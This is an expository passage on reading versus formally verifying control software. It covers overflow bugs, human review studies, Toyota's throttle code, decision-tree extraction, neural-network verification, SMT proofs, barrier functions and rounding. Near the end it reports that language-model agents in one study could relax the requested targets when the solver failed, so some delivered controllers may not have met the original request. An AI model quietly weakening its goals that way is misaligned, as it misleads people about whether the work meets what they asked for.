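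The formula is correct for ordinary arithmetic, but Java's standard integers have 32 bits and cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. Suppose *low* is 1,500,000,000 and *high* is 1,600,000,000. Both numbers and their midpoint, 1,550,000,000, are within the limit, but their sum, 3,100,000,000, is not. The computer keeps only the lowest 32 bits of the sum, which here amounts to subtracting 4,294,967,296, and gets −1,194,967,296. Half of that is −597,483,648, so the program tries to read the entry at a negative position in the list and fails.

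A small change avoids the problem:

*mid* = *low* + (*high* − *low*) / 2

The difference is 100,000,000. Adding half of it, 50,000,000, to *low* gives the correct midpoint without producing a number that is too large.

This fault was hard to find because the line looks like the definition of an average. To see what is wrong, a reader has to remember the size of the largest integer and check whether the sum could exceed it. Testing was also unlikely to reveal the fault, because it appears only in lists of more than a billion entries, and few people had lists that long when Bloch wrote the code. Additional readers with the same training would probably also have assumed that the sum would fit.

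Controllers can fail in the same way, particularly if they count time. A signed 32-bit counter that increases every millisecond reaches its limit after just under 25 days, so the fault could pass every simulated episode and appear after almost a month of continuous operation. Many generated controllers are written in Python, where ordinary integers grow as large as necessary. Translating such a controller into C for the machine can therefore introduce the fault, even if the line of code is almost identical.

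### Judging whether rules are safe

Reviewers of controllers also have to judge whether a set of rules guarantees a good outcome. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people rules for simulated agents and asked whether the rules would always lead to a win in a game. The participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

The game was capture the flag on a grid. To win, the blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red agents, which never moved. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true throughout a period or at some point in it. Each participant saw 30 cases chosen at random from 60. Each case gave a starting position and a set of rules, and participants could answer that the rules guaranteed a win, that no plan could satisfy them, or that they allowed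 a plan that lost.

A simple example, not from the experiment, shows why the task is difficult. Suppose the rules require the blue agent to always avoid red squares, to visit the flag at some time and to be at home at some time. These rules don't guarantee a win, though they seem to, because an agent that starts at home has already met the last requirement and can walk to the flag and stay there. To guarantee a win, the rules must also require the agent to be at home after it has reached the flag.

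Participants' most common error was to judge that the rules guaranteed a win when they actually allowed a loss. They got most of these cases wrong, but were right more often than not when the rules did guarantee a win. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that people may have stopped once they found one winning plan, instead of checking whether every permitted plan won.

Half of the 60 cases were valid, so someone who approved every set of rules without reading it would have scored about 50%. The average participant scored slightly lower. Participants leaned towards approving bad rules, which usually does more harm in a safety review than rejecting good ones.

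Familiarity with formal methods, the techniques behind formal verification, correlated weakly with the score (0.28), and scores varied widely among the 13 people who rated themselves as familiar. Those 13 were also very confident, about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Basili and Selby's code readers judged their own performance much more accurately, but they were estimating how many faults they had found in a whole program, while Siu and colleagues asked for confidence in single answers.

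Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English text, but the format did not significantly affect their scores. More complex rules did not significantly lower scores either, though the longest rule had only 49 symbols.

Siu and colleagues warn against treating 45% as an estimate of how people would perform in real reviews. The task was new to everyone, most participants were volunteers from the general public, and a mistake cost them 67 cents. They had no tools and no examples of the plans the rules would produce. Thirteen people are also too few to say much about experts. The experiment is closer to validating a specification than to reading a controller, because a rule may permit thousands of plans, while most controllers choose one action in each situation.

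People who have studied a formal language do better on simpler questions. Siu and colleagues describe a study in which students on a specification course recognised symbols 89% of the time, correctly interpreted logical implications 79% of the time and understood incomplete operations 63% of the time. In another study, students and researchers judged whether one sequence of events satisfied a rule, and most of their answers were right. Checking one sequence is much easier than checking every sequence a rule allows. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that even these participants had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match.

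Researchers who call such rules readable have usually not tested the claim. Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that described specifications in temporal logic as interpretable, and found 25. None of the 25 reported having anyone other than its authors interpret the specifications. Siu and colleagues propose showing reviewers several specifications and asking which one is valid, so that approval is no longer the easy answer. They also propose showing reviewers examples of the behavior each specification produces.

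### Two reviews of Toyota's throttle control

Experts with far more time can also disagree about a single controller. After drivers in the United States reported that their Toyotas had accelerated without warning, the government asked NASA to examine the electronic throttle control, which sets how far the engine's throttle opens when the driver presses the pedal. NASA's engineers spent about ten months investigating and examined more than 280,000 lines of code. In their 2011 report, they identified no electronic fault that could have caused the dangerous incidents, but cautioned that this did not rule out the electronics as a cause.

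In 2013 Michael Barr, a specialist in embedded software, testified for the plaintiffs in an Oklahoma trial about a fatal crash of a 2005 Toyota Camry. He and his colleagues had studied the source code for more than a year. He testified that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop a task that set the throttle angle and also ran some of the safety checks, leaving the throttle open. The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million in compensation, and the parties settled before it decided on punitive damages. Toyota disagreed with the verdict. It said that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal and that nobody had shown the alleged fault causing a real accident.

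The two reviews contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest, because NASA was looking for the cause of reported incidents, while Barr described a way the system could fail. A fault may exist without having caused any particular crash, and neither review could show from the code alone what had happened in the Camry.

The amount of code made both reviews difficult. At Fagan's speed of 150 lines an hour, one person would need nearly 1,900 hours, or about a year of full-time work, to read 280,000 lines once. A 59-line controller avoids this problem. But part of the disagreement was about hardware. Barr testified that NASA had wrongly believed that the Camry's main memory could correct corrupted bits automatically. Whether memory can do this depends on the chip, so a reviewer who reads only the controller has to get that information from someone else.

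## How does reading a controller differ from verifying it?

Reading a controller shows what each line does, and a careful reader can also work through some cases by hand. Verifying it means establishing that a claim holds in every permitted case. That claim is about the closed loop, so it depends on facts that are not in the code, such as how strongly the plant responds and how old each measurement is when it arrives.

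### A one-line controller with and without a delay

Suppose *x* is the distance of a machine part from its intended position and *u* is the controller's command. At each time step *t*, the plant follows the rule

*x*(*t* + 1) = 1.2*x*(*t*) + 0.5*u*(*t*)

Without a command, any error grows by 20% per step. The controller is a single line:

*u* = −2.2*x*

Anyone can see that this line pushes against the error, and pushes harder when the error is larger. Substituting it into the plant's rule gives the closed loop:

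*x*(*t* + 1) = 1.2*x*(*t*) − 1.1*x*(*t*) = 0.1*x*(*t*)

The error shrinks to a tenth of its size at each step, whatever its starting value. This short calculation proves, for example, that an error of at most 10 at the start never exceeds 10 later. A person can do it by hand, so verification differs from reading in the claim it establishes, whoever does the work. But the calculation needs the numbers 1.2 and 0.5, which are properties of the plant.

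Now suppose each measurement arrives one step late, perhaps because the sensor sends it over a busy network. The controller still multiplies the number it receives by −2.2, but that number describes the previous step:

*x*(*t* + 1) = 1.2*x*(*t*) − 1.1*x*(*t* − 1)

To find out whether errors now shrink or grow, look for solutions in which each step multiplies the error by a fixed number *z*. Putting *x*(*t*) = *z*ᵗ into the rule and simplifying gives

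*z*² = 1.2*z* − 1.1

The roots are the complex numbers 0.6 ± 0.86*i*, so the error swings back and forth. Both have size √1.1, or about 1.05. Swings die out only if the size is below 1, so these grow by about 5% a step and double roughly every 15 steps. The table shows the error at the start and at some later steps, assuming it begins at 10 and the first late reading is also 10.

| Step | Error without delay | Error with measurements one step late |
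|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −9.8 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −12.9 |
| 6 | 0.00001 | 15.4 |
| 9 | almost 0 | −17.2 |
| 13 | almost 0 | 19.2 |

The code is the same in both columns. If *k* stands for the 2.2 in the code, the loop without delay is stable for any *k* between 0.4 and 4.4, so 2.2 is a moderate choice. Below 0.4, the push is too weak to cancel the 20% growth. With the delay, the size of the roots is √(0.5*k*) once the error oscillates, so the upper limit falls to 2 and 2.2 is just outside the range. With *k* = 1, errors would shrink by about 30% a step with or without the delay.

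An experienced control engineer would ask about delays before approving the line. To find them, the engineer would have to examine the sensor, the network and the software that decides when the controller runs.

### Timing in robot software

Many developers of robot software do not guarantee that timing. *Beyond the Control Equations* (Chur, Johnsen and colleagues, 2026) examined 184 controllers in 141 public code repositories, all of which use ROS, the most prominent framework for connecting the parts of a robot's software. Unlike the generated programs in earlier sections, most of these controllers are textbook designs implemented by hand. The most common is the PID controller, which adds three terms based on the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

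Control theory often treats time as continuous, but a program acts in steps. Discretisation, the conversion from one to the other, can lose a design's guarantee if done badly. Suppose a control law sets a cart's velocity to −5 times its distance from a target, and the cart moves at exactly the commanded velocity. In continuous time, the cart always approaches the target. A program that holds each command for *h* seconds multiplies the distance by 1 − 5*h* at every step. If *h* is 0.1, the distance halves each time. If *h* is 0.5, the factor is −1.5, so each step takes the cart past the target to 1.5 times its previous distance on the other side.

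Chur and colleagues found that developers often copied the continuous control law straight into code and let ROS or a software timer set the length of each step. In controllers that contain no model of the plant, such as PID, they found no explicit discretisation method. These programs estimate the error's rate of change by dividing its latest change by the time since the previous step. If two steps happen to be 1 millisecond apart instead of 10, the same measurement noise looks like a change ten times as fast. Chur and colleagues found no filter or other protection against this.

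Some of the controllers have simple safeguards. One PID program returns a command of zero if the elapsed time is zero or the error is not a valid number. Some controllers for wheeled robots brake when the latest command is too old. A reader can follow both rules easily, but whether zero is a safe command depends on the plant. Another 21 controllers predict the robot's movements and solve an optimisation problem to choose each command. Only one of them limits how long the solver can take, although a late solution delays the command just as a late measurement does.

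Testing might not expose these problems. Chur and colleagues found signs of testing in 90 repositories (64%), counting any simulator configuration file as a sign. Developers mostly seem to have judged the simulated robot's behavior by eye. None of the automated tests checked how a controller behaved over time, and no project used formal verification tools or runtime monitoring.

These findings come from public projects, some with little documentation, so commercial robots may do better. Any field tests would also not show up in the code. Chur and colleagues did not measure the controllers' timing in operation, so they can't say how many malfunction.

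Many of the programs were easy to trace because their source files matched the blocks in a control engineer's diagram. Chur and colleagues consider this match helpful but secondary, since even a correct control law does not work if the surrounding software runs it at the wrong time.

### A small tree with a losing case

A controller can also be short, score perfectly and still fail a proof when its timing is exact. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which turns a trained neural network into a decision tree. In each round after the first, the latest tree plays the game, and VIPER records what the network would have done in the situations that arise and fits a new tree to all the records so far. It gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would lose a lot of future reward. At the end it keeps the best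 tree.

One of the tests was a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. A ball bounces around a box 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player slides an 8-unit paddle along the bottom to keep the ball from falling out. The network scored the maximum of 250 in all 50 trial games. The tree that VIPER extracted from it also played perfectly and had only 31 nodes (15 yes-or-no questions and 16 outcomes).

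Fifty perfect games are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8%, by the formula in *ControlHarbor*. To try to rule out failures, Bastani and colleagues used Z3, an SMT solver, which either finds values that satisfy a formula or proves that none exist. They used it to search for a starting state in the upper half of the box from which the ball would not return there within 40 steps. If no such state exists, the ball always comes back and the game never ends. Z3 found one in which the ball started near the edge of the screen and the paddle could move back and forth and miss it.

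Bastani and colleagues examined this losing case by hand and found a region where the decision tree took a clearly poor action. They removed the fault by adding a question at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that region. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also removed it. After each change, Z3 proved in just under five seconds that no losing case remained.

Lengthening the paddle changes the plant but not the tree. The same 31-node tree can lose with the shorter paddle and provably never loses with the longer one, so nobody could tell from its text alone whether it is correct. A reader who also knew the paddle's length and the ball's possible speeds might have found the fault, but Bastani and colleagues don't report that anyone tried before they ran the solver.

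Their experiments with cart-pole, a task in which a cart moves sideways to keep a pole upright, show why the choice of claim to prove matters. A tree with three nodes (one question and two actions) earned the maximum reward while driving the cart to the right. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole would stay up, though only for the first ten steps and with simplified physics. Another tree, trained without the instruction to drive right, also earned the maximum reward, which required only that the pole not fall. But this tree was not stable, meaning that it did not bring the cart and pole back to rest at the target.

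### Proofs about controllers that nobody can read

VIPER's perfect player for Atari Pong was a decision tree with 769 nodes and therefore 385 different outcomes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that such a tree is explainable in principle, because someone could always trace the rules behind an action. It also argues that deep trees are not interpretable, because people cannot carry out the computation themselves.

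A decision tree's structure makes proofs about it faster than proofs about a neural network, even when the tree is too large for a person to follow. For each of five game situations, a computer took less than three seconds to calculate how far the measurements could shift before the tree chose a different action. For a similar question about a neural network for the same game, a tool called Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds in four situations and ran out of time after an hour in the fifth.

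*Reluplex*, by Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), had already proved properties of neural networks that might one day steer aircraft. The networks were trained for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored its decisions in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives another aircraft's distance, direction and heading, along with both aircraft's speeds. It then scores five options: keep the present course, or turn left or right, weakly or strongly. The paper describes the structure of such networks as incomprehensible to humans.

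The tool nevertheless proved that 42 of these networks never advise keeping the present course in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead. It also proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

Reluplex ran out of time on one property entirely and on another for 4 of 45 networks. On one network it found an input for which the advice differed from the table, and Katz and colleagues said retraining would address this. Another property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but people later judged the behavior acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. The specification therefore needed correcting. Katz and colleagues also say that Reluplex cannot fully guarantee that its proofs are sound, because it uses rounded arithmetic.

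All these properties concern a single run of a network, and checking them is called open-loop verification. It leaves out how the aircraft moves after the advice and what the network advises a second later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, included both. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. They started from every near-collision, with the aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards second by second to find the situations that could have led there. They rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, which left a finite number of situations to check.

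The search usually took less than a minute to find a path from a safe distance to a near-collision. Bak and Tran then replayed the flights without rounding and got near-collisions again. In one, the aircraft was already moving clear of the other's path when ACAS Xu turned it back into that path. The prototype networks therefore had proven properties but were unsafe in closed loop, much like the one-line controller with a late measurement.

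Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. At 964 feet per second, they found a near-collision in the original system.

Random simulation would have missed most of what the backward search found. A batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters averaged about 17 near-collisions when the aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07, or about one in every 14 batches, when they were converging vertically. The simulated failures also came from a narrower range of speeds than those the backward search found.

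Network verification has advanced since then. Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight entrants in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 13 tools and 3,618 problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In each problem, a tool must determine whether a network has a certain property. The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network.

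ACAS Xu is still among the benchmarks, with 186 problems and a combined time limit of six hours, or about two minutes per problem. In 2017, Reluplex needed an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove one ACAS Xu property. The time limit doesn't show how many problems the tools solve, and Ladner and colleagues still describe network verification as an open problem.

Most of this progress concerns single runs of a network. Kaulen and colleagues distinguish these from closed-loop problems, such as whether a network can keep a car at a safe distance over time. The 2026 competition includes a benchmark on the stability of neural controllers, but its network has only 275 parameters.

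The organisers also had to tighten their rules on counterexamples. Computers round decimal numbers, so earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke a problem's limits by a tiny amount. One tool could then correctly prove a property while another earned credit for refuting it. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the limits exactly.

Anyone can check a verifier's counterexample by running the network on it. When a verifier reports that it has proved a property, users have to trust its code unless it also supplies a proof that another program can check. A coding agent may have helped write that code. Vibecheck, a verifier that took second place in a 2026 competition, was built by its developers in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code.

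### What readability helps with

Solvers can prove properties of networks that people cannot read, but they cannot check whether the specification itself is right. A solver could pass a thermostat that never turns its heater on if the specification doesn't require heating, whereas anyone who reads the program will see the problem. Tests would also reveal a fault this obvious, but they are less likely to reveal an unwanted rule that applies only in rare conditions. A reader can find such a rule without having to create those conditions.

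Reading also helps people choose what to prove. The one-line controller acts on one measurement and stores nothing, so a reader might ask how old that measurement can be and request a proof for the longest delay the hardware allows. The LunarLander excerpt doesn't test tilt near the ground, so a reader might want a proof that the craft is always upright by then. People can't get such hints from the weights of an ACAS Xu network, so they have to derive the properties to prove from what a collision-avoidance system should do.

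Faults in readable code are easier to repair. Bastani and colleagues could add one question to their decision tree without changing the others, whereas retraining a network can change its output in situations it previously handled well. Both repairs require a new proof, but people can see how far the change to the tree extends.

*Learning Beyond Gradients* describes a larger change of this kind. The first Breakout controller read the positions of the ball and paddle from the game's memory. Codex, a coding agent, later replaced that part with code that finds them in the picture, and kept the rules for predicting the ball's path. The new version scored 310 at first and reached the maximum of 864 after Codex changed when the controller relaxes its nudge. An engineer making the same change would also benefit from having the code that locates the ball and paddle separate from the prediction rules.

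After an accident, investigators who have the recorded measurements can step through a readable controller and find the line that produced each command. This is harder with a neural network. In one near-collision that Bak and Tran describe, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the end, just as the measured angle to the other aircraft jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. They could identify the jump only as a strong candidate for the cause. With a decision tree, they could have checked whether the two angles led to different branches.

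Investigators also need a record of when the sensor took each reading. If the one-line controller caused an accident because its measurements arrived late, every command in the log would still equal −2.2 times the reading the controller had received, so the log would not reveal the fault without those times.

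## How is a controller formally verified?

Engineers verify a controller by stating what the closed loop must do, writing the plant and the program as formulas, and proving that the formulas guarantee the requirement. If they don't, the attempt often produces a counterexample. Engineers must also show that the proof applies to the program that runs on the machine. For a simple plant and a short controller, the proof is only a few lines of arithmetic.

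### A proof in two cases

Take the machine part from the delay example, now with measurements that arrive on time. Its motor can only deliver commands between −1 and 1. An outside disturbance *w*, such as vibration, shifts the part by up to 0.1 in either direction at each step:

*x*(*t* + 1) = 1.2*x*(*t*) + 0.5*u*(*t*) + *w*(*t*)

The controller computes −2*x*, limits the result to the range from −1 to 1, and sends it.

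Under the specification, an error that starts between −2 and 2 must always stay in that range. The proof has to consider only one step, because if no single step can take the error out of the range, an error that starts inside stays inside after any number of steps. Engineers call a set of states that the closed loop cannot leave an invariant set. The model gives no probabilities for the disturbance *w*, so the proof has to hold even if *w* takes its worst possible value at every step.

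When the error is at most 0.5 in size, the motor can deliver the full command −2*x*, and the next error is

1.2*x* − *x* + *w* = 0.2*x* + *w*

Both terms are at most 0.1 in size, so the next error is at most 0.2.

When the error is between 0.5 and 2, the controller sends −1, and the next error is

1.2*x* − 0.5 + *w*

This is smallest when *x* = 0.5 and *w* = −0.1, which gives 0. It is largest when *x* = 2 and *w* = 0.1, which gives exactly 2. Errors between −2 and −0.5 behave the same way with the signs reversed. No state in the range can leave it, so the specification holds.

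The claim fails for a bound of 2.1. If *x* = 2.1 and *w* = 0.1, the next error is 2.52 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 2.12. The motor is already pushing as hard as it can, so if the disturbance stays at 0.1, the distance beyond 2 grows by 20% a step without limit.

Random testing would probably miss this. If each test runs one step from a random starting error within 2.1, with a random disturbance within 0.1 and all values equally likely, about one test in 2,500 ends with an error beyond 2.1, so forty tests would all pass 98% of the time.

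### The same question for an SMT solver

Engineers put the specification to an SMT solver by describing a counterexample. Here, the solver has to find an error *x*, a command *u*, a disturbance *w* and a next error *y* that meet all of these conditions:

- −2 ≤ *x* ≤ 2 (the error starts in the range)
- −0.1 ≤ *w* ≤ 0.1 (the disturbance is within its limits)
- *u* = −2*x* if −0.5 ≤ *x* ≤ 0.5, *u* = −1 if *x* > 0.5, and *u* = 1 if *x* < −0.5 (the controller)
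- *y* = 1.2*x* + 0.5*u* + *w* (the plant)
- *y* > 2 or *y* < −2 (the next error is outside the range)

The answer is "unsatisfiable", meaning no values meet all five conditions at once. Any step out of the range would give such values, so no such step exists and the specification holds for the model. With 2.1 in place of 2, the query becomes satisfiable, and the solver returns values such as *x* = 2.1, *w* = 0.1 and *y* = 2.12.

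A typing mistake can also make a query unsatisfiable. If the first condition were 2 ≤ *x* ≤ −2, no number would meet it and the solver would appear to prove any claim. Engineers can catch this by deleting the last condition and running the query again, since the remaining conditions should have a solution.

This query only adds variables and multiplies them by fixed numbers, and solvers can always settle such queries in principle. Queries that multiply variables together take much longer, and some solvers do not accept functions such as the cosine. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) gave each query 30 seconds. They counted a query as open if it ran out of time or if the solver dReal could only show that a slightly loosened version has a solution. They passed open queries to Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if a small core of trusted code can check every step.

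### From program to formulas

The condition for the controller in the query is a direct translation of its code, with one clause for each path through the program. A program without loops has a finite number of paths and always finishes, so a tool can translate it completely. This is the main reason short code without loops is easier to verify. The number of paths can still double with each yes-or-no test, so 20 independent tests give about a million paths, though a solver can often rule out many at once.

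A tool can also write out every pass of a loop that repeats a fixed number of times. If the number of passes depends on the data, someone has to find a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and after each pass. The closed loop is itself a loop that runs indefinitely, so proving a claim for all time requires an invariant even for a one-line controller. Here the invariant is the range from −2 to 2.

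Ordinary arithmetic and list access also add work to a proof. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) translated 2,045 Rust programs into Lean. In the translation, every addition that could overflow and every access that could fall outside a list becomes an operation that may fail. A proof must then show that it cannot fail, even when this has nothing to do with the answer the program computes.

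Translators also cover only part of a language. The one in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024), which converts robot programs into diagrams of states and transitions, handles only code that uses certain keywords. A model checker then compares each diagram with the safety rules by examining every possible sequence of states. The model lets any yes-or-no sensor reading change at any step. This covers every possible environment but leaves out the physics, so the method suits rules about the order of actions better than claims about position or speed.

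Stored values make a controller harder to verify, even when its code is short. A PID controller, for example, stores the sum of past errors. If the error stays at 0.1, that sum grows without limit, so engineers cannot assume a range for it in the proof unless the program caps it. The invariant then has to cover combinations of the stored sum and the current error, and a suitable set of combinations may be hard to find.

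Some controllers run an optimiser or a simulator at every step, as the Ant program does. Translating all of that into formulas is rarely practical. An engineer can instead let the optimiser return any value within fixed limits. Suppose it may change the final command in the example by up to 0.1. That shifts the next error by up to 0.05, as if the disturbance had grown from 0.1 to 0.15, and the largest range that the proof can cover shrinks from 2 to 1.75. The proof then holds however poor the optimiser's outputs are, as long as they arrive in time.

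### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation runs a program on ranges of values instead of single values. In the example, *x* lies between −2 and 2 and *u* lies between −1 and 1. Adding the extremes gives a next error of up to 2.4 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 3, so the analysis cannot confirm the bound of 2. This is a false alarm, because *u* always pushes against *x* and the two can never both be at their maximum. The analysis includes that impossible case because it treats the two ranges as independent.

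Splitting the range of *x* at −0.5 and 0.5 removes the false alarm. For *x* between 0.5 and 2, the command is always −1 and the next error is between 0 and 2. For *x* between −0.5 and 0.5, the crude calculation gives at most 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.2, which is within the bound.

The method is automatic and can process long programs, including their loops and rounding errors, but it can fail when the true set of states does not fit the shapes the tool uses. Suppose a controller stores two numbers, and each step rotates the point they define by 45 degrees around zero and brings it 10% closer. Both numbers approach zero, but a tool that uses boxes cannot prove it. If a box runs from −1 to 1 in both directions, its corner (1, 1) moves to (0, 1.27), which is outside the box. A tool that uses circles around zero can prove it, because every point on such a circle moves inwards.

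Control software often contains such rotations, usually stretched, so ellipses fit its values better than boxes do. *Using Ellipsoidal Domains to Analyze Control Systems Software* (2009) describes an analysis that follows an ellipsoid through a controller's loop and produces a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. The proof shows that the controller's stored values stay bounded, but it does not cover the plant.

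### Deductive proof with contracts

A contract states what must be true before a piece of code runs and what the code guarantees afterwards. For one step of the example, the contract requires an error of at most 2 and guarantees that the next error is at most 2. A tool combines the contract with the code and generates verification conditions, which are formulas that must all be true for the code to meet its contract. Solvers prove the easier ones, and people or proof assistants handle the rest.

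Contracts suit controllers with loops and stored values because the author can state any invariant that the logic can express. *Control software analysis, Part I Open-loop properties* (2008) attaches invariants to the lines of a controller written in MATLAB to show that its stored values never leave an ellipsoid. *Control software analysis, part II* (2008) extends the method to the closed loop by placing a program for the plant beside the controller's. The plant's program stays the same when the controller's language changes from MATLAB to C.

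The drawback is the labour of finding invariants. If a proof attempt fails, the claim may be false, or it may be true but need a stronger invariant. In the example, an error that starts below 1 always stays below 2.3, but one-step induction cannot prove this because an error of 2.288 can rise above 2.3 in one step. The proof succeeds once someone replaces 2.3 with the stronger bound of 2.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

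An invariant set shows that the error stays in range, but a controller that left the part at 1.9 forever would also satisfy that specification. To prove that the error shrinks, engineers use a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and smaller after every step.

In the example without disturbance, *x*² falls for every nonzero error below 2.5. With the disturbance, *x*² still falls whenever the error is between 0.125 and 2, but closer to the target the disturbance can raise it. The controller therefore brings the part near its target but is not guaranteed to hold it exactly there. Even if the disturbance pushes outwards at every step, an error of 1.9 falls below 0.5 within 15 steps.

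A barrier function proves that the closed loop never reaches an unsafe state. The function is zero or more at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state, and the closed loop can never take it below zero. In the example, 4 − *x*² is a barrier function that rules out errors above 2.

Cao and colleagues work through a harder case, a plant with two variables and a cosine in its equations. The plant starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a circle of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). A language model proposed a controller together with the barrier function 1 − *x*₁² − *x*₂², which is zero on the circle of radius 1 around the origin. SMT solvers proved that the controller's commands stay within their limits and that the function has the right sign at the starting and unsafe states. They could not prove within 30 seconds that the plant moves inwards everywhere on the circle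 around the origin, because the formula for that condition contains the cosine. A language model then wrote a proof of the condition in Lean, which Lean accepted on the third attempt.

These functions reduce a claim about all future behavior to inequalities about single states, which can be checked without solving the plant's equations. The hard part is finding a suitable function. A failed search doesn't show that the claim is false, since another function might have worked.

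A common approach, sum-of-squares programming, shows that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. This becomes hard when the barrier function is unknown, because the conditions then contain products of unknowns. Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, had a language model propose the function, which leaves a convex problem that solvers handle efficiently. They report speedups of several orders of magnitude over numerical searches. But sum-of-squares solvers use rounded arithmetic. The method also requires polynomials, so engineers often replace a cosine with a polynomial approximation.

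### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates the set of all states the closed loop could be in after one step, two steps and so on. If the error in the example starts between 1 and 1.5, it lies between 0.6 and 1.4 after one step and between 0.12 and 1.28 after two. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the number of steps calculated. When a set fits inside an earlier one, the proof may extend to all time. Bak and Tran searched for near-collisions in ACAS Xu by applying the same idea backwards from the unsafe states.

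The method handles complicated physics well over short periods. But the exact sets soon have awkward shapes, so tools enclose them in simpler sets that are slightly too large. The excess can grow at each step until the enclosing sets include unsafe states that the real system never reaches.

A wildlife problem in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) shows how deductive proof can cover unlimited time. A forest department must keep a predator and its prey above minimum numbers forever, but can add animals only at unpredictable intervals. In a 2025 competition, verification tools had to follow similar equations for only 3.64 units of time. Kabra and colleagues' proof uses the pair of population sizes at which births and deaths balance. If the department tops up both species to those sizes, the populations stay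 there however long the next interval lasts. The proof also covers every permitted value of the birth and death rates, because it treats them as symbols.

### Building a controller together with its proof

Synthesis computes a controller that satisfies a specification for a given plant model. One method divides the range of each variable into cells and calculates where the plant could go next from each cell under each command. In the example, an error in the cell from 1.9 to 2 moves to between 1.68 and 2 under the command −1. Under the command 0, it moves out of range, to between 2.18 and 2.5, so the method deletes that command for that cell. A cell with no commands left is also treated as unsafe, and the method repeats the calculation until it deletes no more commands. The remaining commands form the controller, and the calculation proves that they keep the plant in range.

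The number of cells limits this method. With 100 cells per variable, two variables need 10,000 cells. LunarLander has six continuous variables, so it would need a trillion. The result is also a large table, which people cannot read the way they can read a 59-line program.

*LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (Bayat, Abate and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a vehicle model with three variables. A language model turned an English description of the obstacles and the target into a formal problem, which the synthesis tool solved. A second model compared the formal problem with the description. Together, the two models produced correct code for 39 of 60 descriptions. The paper reports an 80% success rate, but it counts a task as solved if at least one of its three wordings led to correct code. Bayat and colleagues allowed only two rounds of correction, because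 in longer exchanges the second model sometimes accepted code that looked valid but was wrong.

For linear plants, where the next state is a weighted sum of the present state, the command and the disturbance, convex optimisation can produce a controller without a grid. In *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used language-model agents to set up such problems for 14 plants with two to four variables. The solver returns the controller's constants and a proven limit on how strongly disturbances affect the output. All 14 attempts produced a stable controller, compared with 57% for a single run of the solver. But an agent could relax the targets when the solver found no solution, so some controllers may not have met the original request.

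The optimisation problem in that study also has no limit on the command. If the motor's limit were left out of the machine-part example, the controller could be proved stable from any starting error, even though the real loop is safe only for starting errors up to 2.

*NL2RCtrl* (2026) points out that the guarantees for synthesised controllers usually assume the translation from English was correct. It estimates the risk of a mistranslation by asking a language model for many translations and grouping those with the same meaning.

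### Connecting the proof to the running program

The proofs above use exact numbers, while computers round most decimals. In standard double precision, adding 0.1 ten times gives slightly less than 1. A controller that counts time this way and switches a valve when the total reaches 1 will switch it one step late.

Such inaccuracies can invalidate a proof that has no margin. In the example with a bound of 2, an error of 2 can lead to a next error of exactly 2, so if the motor delivers −0.99 instead of −1, the next error can be 2.005. With a bound of 1.9, the next error is at most 1.88. This margin of 0.02 allows the command to be wrong by up to 0.04, far more than rounding would cause in this program.

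*Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code* (2025) follows the same plan for larger controllers. It first proves that the stored values stay in an ellipsoid under exact arithmetic. It then bounds the rounding error of each value and proves that the rounded values stay inside it too. An SMT solver can also model rounding bit by bit, but such queries are usually much slower.

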